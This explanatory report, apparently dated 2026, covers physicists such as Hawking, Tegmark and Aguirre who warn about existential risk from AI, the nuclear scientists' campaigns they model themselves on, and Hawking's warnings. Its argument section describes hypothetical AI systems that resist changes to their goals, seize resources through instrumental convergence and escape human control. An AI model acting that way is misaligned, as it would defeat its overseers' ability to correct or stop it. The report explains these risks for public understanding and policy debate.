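# Physicists as founders and public voices of concern about existential risk from AI

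## Who the physicists are and what they warned about

Since the early 2000s, and much more loudly since 2014, a small group of physicists and astronomers has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. The best known of them are Stephen Hawking, Martin Rees, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Frank Wilczek. None of the five made his name in AI or came up with the idea, but they brought it an audience and soon organised around it, through institutes, conferences, research funding and open letters.

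On 1 May 2014, three of these physicists published a warning with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, prompted by a new Hollywood film about machine intelligence. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) argued that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on how to avoid that outcome.

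### The people

Hawking, who died in 2018, was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge known for his work on black holes and quantum gravity. He was probably the most famous scientist alive at the time, which is the main reason his warnings spread. Rees is an astrophysicist who was Britain's Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and is a former president of the Royal Society. He writes about several kinds of technological catastrophe, including those AI might cause.

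Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked mainly on cosmology for about 25 years before turning to machine learning in the 2010s. Much of his cosmology involved calculating precise figures for the early universe from its leftover radiation. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, the most active of the bodies the group created. Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, co-founded the institute, became its executive director and co-founded the forecasting platform Metaculus. He and Tegmark had already written together on quantum mechanics in an infinite universe. Wilczek, also at MIT, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in physics for work on the strong nuclear force. He has played a smaller part, mostly lending his name and attending events.

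Several people from other fields were equal partners. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, studied physics but made his career in software. He helped to found both the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. His co-founders at Cambridge were Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. At the Future of Life Institute they were Tegmark, Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a doctoral student at Boston University, and Viktoriya Krakovna, who became a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind. Of that institute's five founders, only Tegmark and Aguirre were working physicists. Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, was the only AI researcher who signed the 2014 article. The groups overlapped heavily. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted when the article appeared that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge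 centre's advisory board.

Critics dispute whether a career in physics gives anyone special standing on AI. To judge that, readers need to know what the physicists warned about.

### Four terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of *existential risk* in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts dangers by how widely they reach and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The classification depends more on whether recovery is possible than on the amount of suffering, so Bostrom counted a conventional world war as endurable because humanity could eventually rebuild.

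In the AI debate, "existential risk" usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom's wording covers intelligent life from Earth, which would include machines that replaced humanity and then flourished. One could therefore argue that such a replacement would not be an existential catastrophe, though most of the people in this report would disagree.

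*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but there is no agreed precise definition, even among the founders of a single institute. Tegmark and Tallinn co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Those scores are now dated, but the test is still usable.

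Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defined AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. A system that answered every test question brilliantly but needed a person to direct each step could therefore count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but not under Aguirre's. He calls capable systems that lack the full combination and stay under human control *Tool AI*, and he wants developers to build those instead. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison with humans altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that speed of adaptation to new tasks would be a better measure. Because definitions differ this much, a prediction that AGI will arrive by some year means little unless one knows which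 definition it uses.

The meaning of *superintelligence* is less contested. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not qualify either, because they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect. Bostrom pointed out, for example, that you cannot hold a conversation with the scientific community. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a call for a ban published by the Future of Life Institute, uses the term similarly, for AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

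*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Many researchers treat it as a technical problem. Aguirre thinks many of the dangers of AI would remain even if they solved it, because much of the work of managing AI becomes extremely hard or intractable once systems surpass human intelligence.

### The argument

Versions differ in detail, but nearly all of them come down to three premises and a conclusion.

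1. Machines can exceed human ability across most or all intellectual tasks.
2. A system that capable may pursue goals its makers did not intend.
3. People could find such a system hard to correct or stop.
4. So the outcome could be catastrophic and irreversible.

Hawking and his co-authors appealed to physics for their first premise. Brains are arrangements of particles that compute, and no physical law stops other arrangements from computing better. Physicists can speak most directly to this step, but it is modest because it shows only that machines that compute better than brains are physically possible, not when or how they could be built. The four could cite as evidence of progress self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and phone assistants such as Siri.

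There is much less room to doubt the first premise in December 2026 than there was in 2014. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Mathematics is only one of the abilities that the first premise covers.

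An older argument holds that machines would not stop at the human level. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer, then use the gain to find further improvements. He called this an "intelligence explosion". It would leave people less time to notice a mistake. In 2003 Bostrom thought the final stretch, from roughly human level to superintelligence, might take days. The rest of the argument would still hold, though, if machines overtook humans slowly.

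Two quite different arguments have supported the second premise. In the early one, a programmer writes down the wrong goal. Bostrom imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, which it does by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. His other example, now a cliché, was a machine whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Neither machine is malfunctioning or malicious. Intelligence, in the sense of skill at achieving goals, does not determine what those goals are. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis, and part of it is easy to accept. The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of the overall argument, agreed when pressed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016).

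The second version fits modern systems better, because nobody writes down their goals. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the network scores well on some task. Aguirre explains that developers choose the score but not what the network will do in situations the training never covered, and they cannot work that out by inspecting the weights. So the worry has shifted from a badly worded instruction to a goal that no one can inspect. This is arguably worse than the situation Bostrom described, but it also makes his tidy examples a poor guide to how a present-day system would go wrong.

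Bostrom argued that a machine with the wrong goal would be hard to correct because it would judge any change to that goal as it judges everything else, by whether the change serves the goal it already has. Suppose a system's top goal is X, and its operators propose to change it to Y. A successor that pursues Y will produce less X, so the system will resist the change, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. Bostrom took comfort from the same reasoning, because it implies that a superintelligence that starts out friendly would have no reason to stop being so.

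He limited the argument to systems with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, a condition that people often drop when they retell it. Humans, with their competing drives, may have no such goal structure, and whether trained neural networks have one is an open question. Aguirre's case for the third premise does not depend on this condition. He relies on the difficulty of supervising a system that is faster than its supervisors and that they can neither understand nor predict. He draws a much stronger conclusion, that such a system would be uncontrollable by its nature. The 2014 authors had left the matter open, writing that the long-term impact depended on "whether it can be controlled at all".

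The argument for catastrophe also depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require the same means, such as energy, materials and freedom from interference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, told Caplan that the paperclip machine does not hate anyone but could use the atoms in human bodies, so leaving people alive would mean fewer paperclips. *But why would the AI kill us* applies the same reasoning to the energy stored in the biosphere. If the system has by then outgrown human control, people could not try again, which makes the risk existential in Bostrom's sense, unlike the risk of even a very large industrial accident.

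Every line of the argument contains a "can", a "may" or a "could", so it establishes only a possibility. Someone might accept all of it and still put the odds at one in a thousand. Much of the later disagreement is about those odds, and about how much to do when nobody knows them.

### Whose argument it was

Almost none of this came from the physicists. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first with the aim of speeding AI up. By June 2001 he had published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length treatment of how to make an advanced AI benevolent. It already discussed the machine that consumes the solar system while working on the Riemann hypothesis. (A mathematician and an AI system have since settled the hypothesis without such a disaster, but that is little evidence against the thought experiment, which concerned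 a machine able to overpower its makers.) Yudkowsky had a sceptic raise the scenario and was fairly hopeful about the answer, because people recognise at once that such behaviour is unfriendly, and an AI that fully understood their judgement might recognise it too.

Bostrom's papers followed in 2002 and 2003, the second citing Yudkowsky on friendliness as a top goal. In his rough ranking of sudden ways humanity could end, Bostrom put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He concluded in 2003 that the overall risk was probably lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could then protect them from other technologies. Twenty-two years later the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* cited much the same danger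 but demanded a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

The physicists acknowledged their debt to others. The 2014 article credits Good and the writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, and it lists Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford among the few places doing serious work. Scientific American oversimplified, at least in Musk's case, when it described the public alarm of Bill Gates, Hawking and Elon Musk as a response to an initiative by Tegmark. Musk had been recommending Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to his followers in August 2014. Tegmark's contribution was to organise scattered alarm by holding meetings, raising money and collecting signatures.

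### Bodies and documents, in order

The dates for the Future of Life Institute's own activities up to 2023 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*.

- **2003:** Rees's book *Our Final Century*.
- **2012:** the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge.
- **May 2014:** the article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, and the launch of the Future of Life Institute at MIT.
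- **January 2015:** the institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico, with an open letter on research priorities. A grant programme followed the same year.
- **2015:** Metaculus.
- **January 2017:** the conference at Asilomar, California, and the Asilomar AI Principles.
- **March 2023:** *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter.
- **2023:** a proposal by Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety.
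- **March 2025:** Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.
- **October 2025:** the *Statement on Superintelligence*.
- **March 2026:** the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the institute organised with backers from across American politics.

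## The nuclear scientists' campaigns as a model

The Future of Life Institute inherited most of its methods from physicists alarmed by nuclear weapons. From 1939 onwards, those physicists wrote to heads of government, collected signatures from eminent people and held private international conferences. People who warn about AI often cite these campaigns as evidence that scientists can steer a dangerous technology, though the most famous one tried to get the United States to work on a bomb. Some of the campaigns probably helped restrain the arms race, and others failed outright.

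### Before Hiroshima

In 1939 the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt about it and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, held the letter until he could read it to Roosevelt in person on 11 October. By November the government had an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments (Library of Congress, 2020).

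Popular accounts trace the atomic bomb to Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, credits the letter with precipitating the Manhattan Project, and the Nuclear Museum calls it vital. The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that it made much difference. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and by early 1941 the uranium committee had concluded only that bombs were possible in theory and unlikely to arrive soon. The push came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee had worked out that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. It sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to the United States to make sure the Americans understood this. The science administrator Vannevar Bush took over the work only after that, and turned it into a serious weapons programme.

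After the war, the government inserted copies of Einstein's letter into its official account of the project. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, and Wellerstein thinks that Einstein's apparent approval helped officials justify what they had done. So the letter, the best-known case of a scientist's warning prompting a government to act, is famous partly because that government used it for public relations.

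The fear behind the letter also turned out to be exaggerated. *The responsibility of scientists* (Rovelli, 2026), a physicist's appeal against rearmament, points out that Germany had nothing comparable to the Manhattan Project. This is an awkward precedent for AI developers, who often justify their speed by pointing to a less careful rival.

By the spring of 1945 Szilard wanted to slow things down. He again went through Einstein, who, according to the CERN Courier, wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but the president died in April before they could meet. Szilard then joined a committee under the physicist James Franck at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. On 11 June, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States first demonstrate the weapon to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

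Their argument was mostly about what would happen after the war. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any agreement to control nuclear weapons would need, and without an agreement other countries would catch up. Secrecy could not stop them, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. The United States could not corner the world's uranium either, since a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. Franck and colleagues expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

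The Franck Report's forecast was very good, but it did not change the decision to use the bomb. On 21 June, the committee advising President Truman on the bomb reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using it, according to Wikipedia's article on the report.

Szilard's last attempt was a petition. An early version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the war, and 59 people signed it. Szilard then softened the text to win wider support. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. It had 70 signatures, including Szilard's. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from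 the archives, found two later lists in the same file that sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and give employment end dates for many of them. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### The Bulletin, the manifesto and Pugwash

After the war the scientists could speak openly. Several from the Chicago laboratory helped to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the magazine introduced the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its experts think humanity is to midnight, the point at which it destroys itself. The clock started at seven minutes to midnight. A panel sets it by judgement rather than by formula.

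A bigger wave of protest followed an accident in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, was far more powerful than expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, killing one of the crew. The test broke the secrecy around the new weapon. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) write that scientists played a key part in what followed by challenging official claims that fallout posed little danger.

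In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Ten of its eleven signatories had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. The manifesto warned that hydrogen bombs had put the survival of the human race in doubt and called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet.

Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, and the Pugwash conferences became a regular event. Participants came as individuals and talked in private, so Americans and Soviets could try out ideas on each other without committing their governments. That privacy also makes it hard to find out what the talks achieved.

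The best evidence concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The argument for limits was that a country with good defences might think it could strike first and survive the reply, and its rival would have to build more missiles to get through. Soviet participants at Pugwash did not accept this at first, and the Americans there worked hard to persuade them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who used the Moscow archives to trace the effect on Soviet policy, looks back on that research in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues' *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019). The archives need careful reading, because one document he found particularly valuable was a 1972 report in which the head of the Soviet Pugwash group was trying to justify continued government support for it.

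The evidence that the Pugwash conferences helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, is more mixed. British Pugwash (2025) states that the conferences are "widely credited" with laying the treaty's foundations, but it is an organisation describing its own record. The public was also frightened of fallout. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, a talk to a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, the physicist von Hippel (2025) said that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged. His first example was the test ban, which followed the Bravo explosion. Scientists had explained the danger and voters supplied much of the pressure, so it is hard to say how much the private meetings added.

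Some later claims go well beyond this. Rovelli writes that the leaders of the time heard the scientists, then mentions the peaceful end of the Cuban Missile Crisis and treaties that cut nuclear stockpiles by 80 per cent. These events followed the scientists' warnings, but that does not show that the warnings caused them. His case is stronger for Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who himself acknowledged the scientists' influence.

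Historians are more cautious. Kraft and colleagues distinguish direct influence on a government's policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which it makes policy. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Its influence is hard to assess because many of the relevant records are still classified, and *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) also cites the organisation's complexity. Lodovica Clavarino, one of Evangelista's fellow reviewers, notes that Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, wrote many of the works about it. But not all insiders make large claims for Pugwash. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025) refers to its "modest impact on world politics", and Christiansen was part of the Pugwash group at a major conference in 2026.

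Governments also tried to influence the scientists. The Chinese authorities controlled their delegation, and in the early 1960s the US State Department barred some of its arms-control advisers from holding separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name. Critics in Washington called Pugwash a communist front. American and Chinese AI researchers who attempted similar talks today could expect much the same treatment.

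### How AI campaigners use the model

In *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* (2015), an interview with Pogue, Tegmark compared worrying about AI with trying to explain the danger of nuclear weapons in 1925, when they were just an idea. The Guardian reported in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that he had urged AI companies to make safety calculations like those physicists made before the first nuclear test. He and Aguirre have also written together for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on AI and nuclear risk. Yudkowsky's institute researched early efforts to avert predicted problems. As part of that research, Katja Grace asked the historian Alex Wellerstein about Szilard's preparations for nuclear weapons, including his attempt to use a patent on the chain reaction, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014).

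The Future of Life Institute has campaigned directly on nuclear weapons. By its own count, it mobilised 3,700 scientists in 100 countries, including 30 Nobel laureates, in support of the 2017 United Nations treaty banning the weapons, and it showed a video at the UN during the proceedings. The treaty passed with 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. A large coalition of other groups had been pressing for a ban for years, so nobody can isolate the institute's contribution.

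That October the institute gave its first Future of Life Award to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis. His refusal illustrates the case for keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions. The institute made that case more directly in 2023 with *Artificial Escalation*, a short film in which rivalry between the United States and China leads both to put AI into their nuclear systems, with disastrous results.

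The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists now counts AI among the dangers it tracks. On 27 January 2026 it set the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) treats AI as a secondary concern, after the nuclear arms race, climate change and new biological dangers. The board worried that armed forces are adopting AI despite its unreliability, that it could help someone design new pathogens, and that it spreads disinformation. It also criticised the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety. The accompanying note, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), adds that commanders could come to depend too heavily on opaque systems even if a human always makes the final decision to launch.

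Neither text mentions a superintelligence that escapes human control. The board treats AI mainly as something that worsens older dangers, so the Clock offers little support for Tegmark and Aguirre's argument. The board's chair, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, goes further when he speaks for himself. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported his comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project, under a headline calling AI the atomic bomb of this era. When an interviewer asked him about researchers who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, he welcomed the fact that the world could finally discuss such risks.

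The most literal revival of the 1950s campaigns came in July 2026, when Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met at the papal summer residence near Rome. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists Pugwash among the organising partners. The declaration they adopted, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), ends with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". It calls for a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command and a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development. It also opposes letting AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and stop them. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Nikita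 Gryazin as saying that the declaration's practical value will depend on what follows.

### How far the analogy holds

The Bulletin has also published one of the more careful criticisms of the comparison. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that both technologies carry catastrophic risks and set off races between great powers, but they think the differences matter more.

Companies build most AI, whereas the bomb was a government project. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. A treaty between states would therefore achieve little unless each state could control its own companies. One precedent is the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country answerable for what its companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero recommend the same principle for AI. Private development also helps campaigners, because AI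 developers can speak publicly, whereas wartime secrecy kept Szilard and Franck from going to the press. In July 2026 more than 1,300 developers and company leaders warned that they could be close to automating AI research. They are closer counterparts to the Chicago scientists than Tegmark or Aguirre are, because they are building the technology.

Copying is a harder problem. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and to move unnoticed, while a trained AI model is a file. Once a developer releases it, anyone can copy it, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little extra training. *Should AI Be Open*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, describes a hypothetical bomb that people could build from Model T engine parts and that would tend to destroy a hemisphere if they made a small mistake.

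Supporters of controls reply that training a leading model is much harder than copying one. Training takes large numbers of advanced chips, and Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Franck's committee had similar ideas for uranium, suggesting that governments could either ration the ore or allow unlimited production and account for every pound. But AI is getting much cheaper, so a limit on chips that works now may not work in a few years. This is probably the most damaging difference, because controls would have to keep tightening to remain as effective.

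After August 1945 nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb did, but AI had caused no mass deaths when Klyman and Piliero wrote. They observe that nuclear controls were a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Tegmark's comparison with 1925 is meant to answer this, and the Franck Report supports him up to a point, because it predicted the arms race five weeks before the first nuclear test. However, the nuclear scientists understood their weapon far better than anyone understands advanced AI. They could estimate that a bomb with 20 kilograms of active material, working at 6% efficiency, would equal about 20,000 tons of TNT, whereas nobody can make an equivalent calculation of how a more capable AI system would behave.

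The scientists' record of persuading governments is also discouraging. The Chicago scientists' warnings before Hiroshima changed nothing, and the test ban came after the world had seen fallout poison a fishing crew. If governments treat AI the same way, they will act after a disaster, which will be too late if humanity does not survive the first one. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to the image of sudden destruction. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison than nuclear war, and warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that helped to drive the arms race.

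The nuclear scientists worried about verification from the start. Franck and colleagues insisted that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" without real controls. Nuclear inspectors know what to look for, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade. AI has no such dividing line, since the same model that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero therefore want governments to concentrate on conduct. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and give notice of them. They suggest countries could give similar notice of large AI training runs.

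Those who want a slowdown are asking for more than that, and many of the tools for verifying one do not exist yet. In their July 2026 appeal, AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing research. The test ban suggests a way to begin before such tools are complete. Its negotiators could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they exempted those tests and banned the ones that other countries could detect from a distance.

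## Stephen Hawking's warnings, 2014 to 2018

Hawking warned about AI about ten times in the last four years of his life, in articles, interviews, speeches and open letters. Most people know only one sentence from these warnings, which he said in a BBC interview in December 2014. The rest is milder and more repetitive, and a surprising amount of it came from other people. Throughout, he claimed that no physical law stops machines from surpassing brains, and that the result could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

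### The article of May 2014

Readers of The Independent could easily have taken the 2014 article for Hawking's own work. The headline named only him, the line below it credited "a group of leading scientists", and the names of Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek appeared at the very end. Wei had already quoted a nearly identical version in a blog post of 22 April, *We should take Skynet seriously*. Häggström (2014), a Swedish mathematician, said he would bet that Tegmark had proposed and written the article, because it so closely resembled an earlier piece by Tegmark in content and style. If he was right, Tegmark's role was similar to Szilard's with Einstein in 1939.

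Hawking and his three co-authors sorted the effects of AI by how soon they might come. Armed forces were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. Next, AI might bring both great wealth and great economic disruption. Later, machines could out-invent scientists, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons beyond human understanding. The co-authors imagined a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. The comparison makes the lack of preparation look absurd, but it assumes that the aliens are coming, whereas AI researchers disagreed about when such machines would arrive. The four asked only for more research and some thought about how to improve the odds of a good outcome.

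### One sentence on the BBC

In December 2014 the BBC asked Hawking about his new communication system, which Intel had developed with help from the British company SwiftKey. Its software used a basic form of AI to learn how he wrote and suggest his next word. He replied that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he argued that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, and that it would supersede humans because slow biological evolution would keep them from competing.

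These two sentences summarize Good's intelligence explosion, but it doesn't follow that machines that overtake humans would kill them. Humans overtook chimpanzees long ago, and chimpanzees still exist, though they have little control over the conditions they live in.

*Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), an AFP report carried by Space Daily, includes a remark that the short quotation left out. Just before the famous sentence, Hawking had said that the primitive forms of AI people already had were very useful. AFP then compared his scenario to the *Terminator* films, in which machines hunt people down. The BBC paraphrased the favourable remark further down its page and included a dissenting view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades but thought people would stay in charge of it for "a decently long time".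 He added that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than humans would infinitely help them, ignore them or conceivably destroy them. Hawking later used almost exactly the same words.

### Malice and competence

Hawking explained his warnings best on the discussion site Reddit. According to *Science AMA Series*, the archived notice of the session, moderators gathered questions on 27 July 2015 and let him choose which to answer. He wrote at about 15 words a minute, so the replies took weeks of his free time (UPI, 2015). The moderators posted them in October, and Tegmark (2015) republished the ones about AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

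A teacher of AI complained to Hawking about having "The Terminator Conversation" with every class. The teacher told students that software has no motives and only optimises a function that people wrote, and asked Hawking whether he disagreed. Hawking said he did not, and blamed the media for the confusion. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, because a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match theirs. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an ants' nest without hating ants.

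A biologist raised a harder objection, that living things compete for resources because natural selection favoured the ones that reproduced, and an AI would have no such history. Hawking accepted that a designed AI could in principle have any goal. But, citing Omohundro, he argued that a very intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. This gives a reason, missing from his BBC answer, why a machine that overtakes people might also take the resources they live on.

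Hawking told readers to distrust anyone who was sure that human-level AI would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime, because AI researchers did not agree on when it would come. He warned that once an AI became better than people at designing AI, machines might end up further above humans in intelligence than humans are above snails. He wanted researchers to aim for beneficial intelligence rather than intelligence of any kind, and to start at once because the work might take decades. Asked about unemployment, he said that everyone could live in luxury if the owners of the machines shared the wealth, but that the trend so far was towards greater inequality.

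The Independent reported Hawking's comments under a headline about AI wiping out humanity, and said that machines might kill people "by accident". That phrase misses the point of his ant analogy, in which the engineer builds the dam knowing that it will flood the nest.

### A research centre and a will of its own

By 2016, some of the research Hawking had asked for was under way. On 19 October he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Huw Price was its academic director. Its first three years covered seven projects, including one on regulating autonomous weapons and another on trust and transparency. "I am very glad that someone was listening to me," Hawking told the audience, according to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*.

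Hawking restated the first of his two constant claims more boldly. In 2014 he and his co-authors had argued only that no physical law rules out arrangements of particles better than those in the human brain. Now he said he believed there was "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers could in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. He also warned that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with humanity's. This is consistent with his Reddit answers if a "will" is just a goal that the makers did not choose, but readers could easily take the phrase in the *Terminator* sense he had complained about a year earlier.

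The AI pioneer Maggie Boden, who spoke at the same event, had nearly the opposite worry. She thought the grave dangers came from AI's limitations, if people used it uncritically. The Conversation published a sceptical reply to Hawking's speech, questioning the motives behind such warnings and focusing on the technology industry's own interest in them. That objection applies more to Musk, who helped to launch OpenAI, than to a cosmologist. ShortList's headline, *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen*, left out Hawking's suggestion that AI could also be the best.

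Hawking wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but he did not ask developers to stop making AI more capable. International Business Times' *Stephen Hawking is really worried about artificial intelligence* reports that he said in January 2016 that humanity would not stop or reverse progress, so it had to recognise and control the dangers. The Future of Life Institute's later calls for a pause and a prohibition go well beyond this. In a December 2016 Guardian article, quoted in domain-b's *Stephen Hawking warns again against AI, says it could replace humans* (2017), he also expected AI to destroy jobs deep into the middle classes and leave only the most caring, creative or supervisory roles.

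### World government and computer viruses

The Times interviewed Hawking in March 2017, when the City of London gave him its honorary freedom. He said that human aggression, a product of evolution, might now destroy humanity through nuclear or biological war. He added that acting on such threats in time "might mean some form of world government", which might itself become a tyranny. The Washington Examiner's *Stephen Hawking floats a 'world government' to protect humanity from dangerous tech* does not mention AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking calls for 'world government' to stop a robot uprising* reported that AI was among his concerns, but only inferred that he was alluding to machines beyond human control. That November, an article from the World Economic Forum (2017) reported that he had said in the interview that an AI apocalypse was impending.

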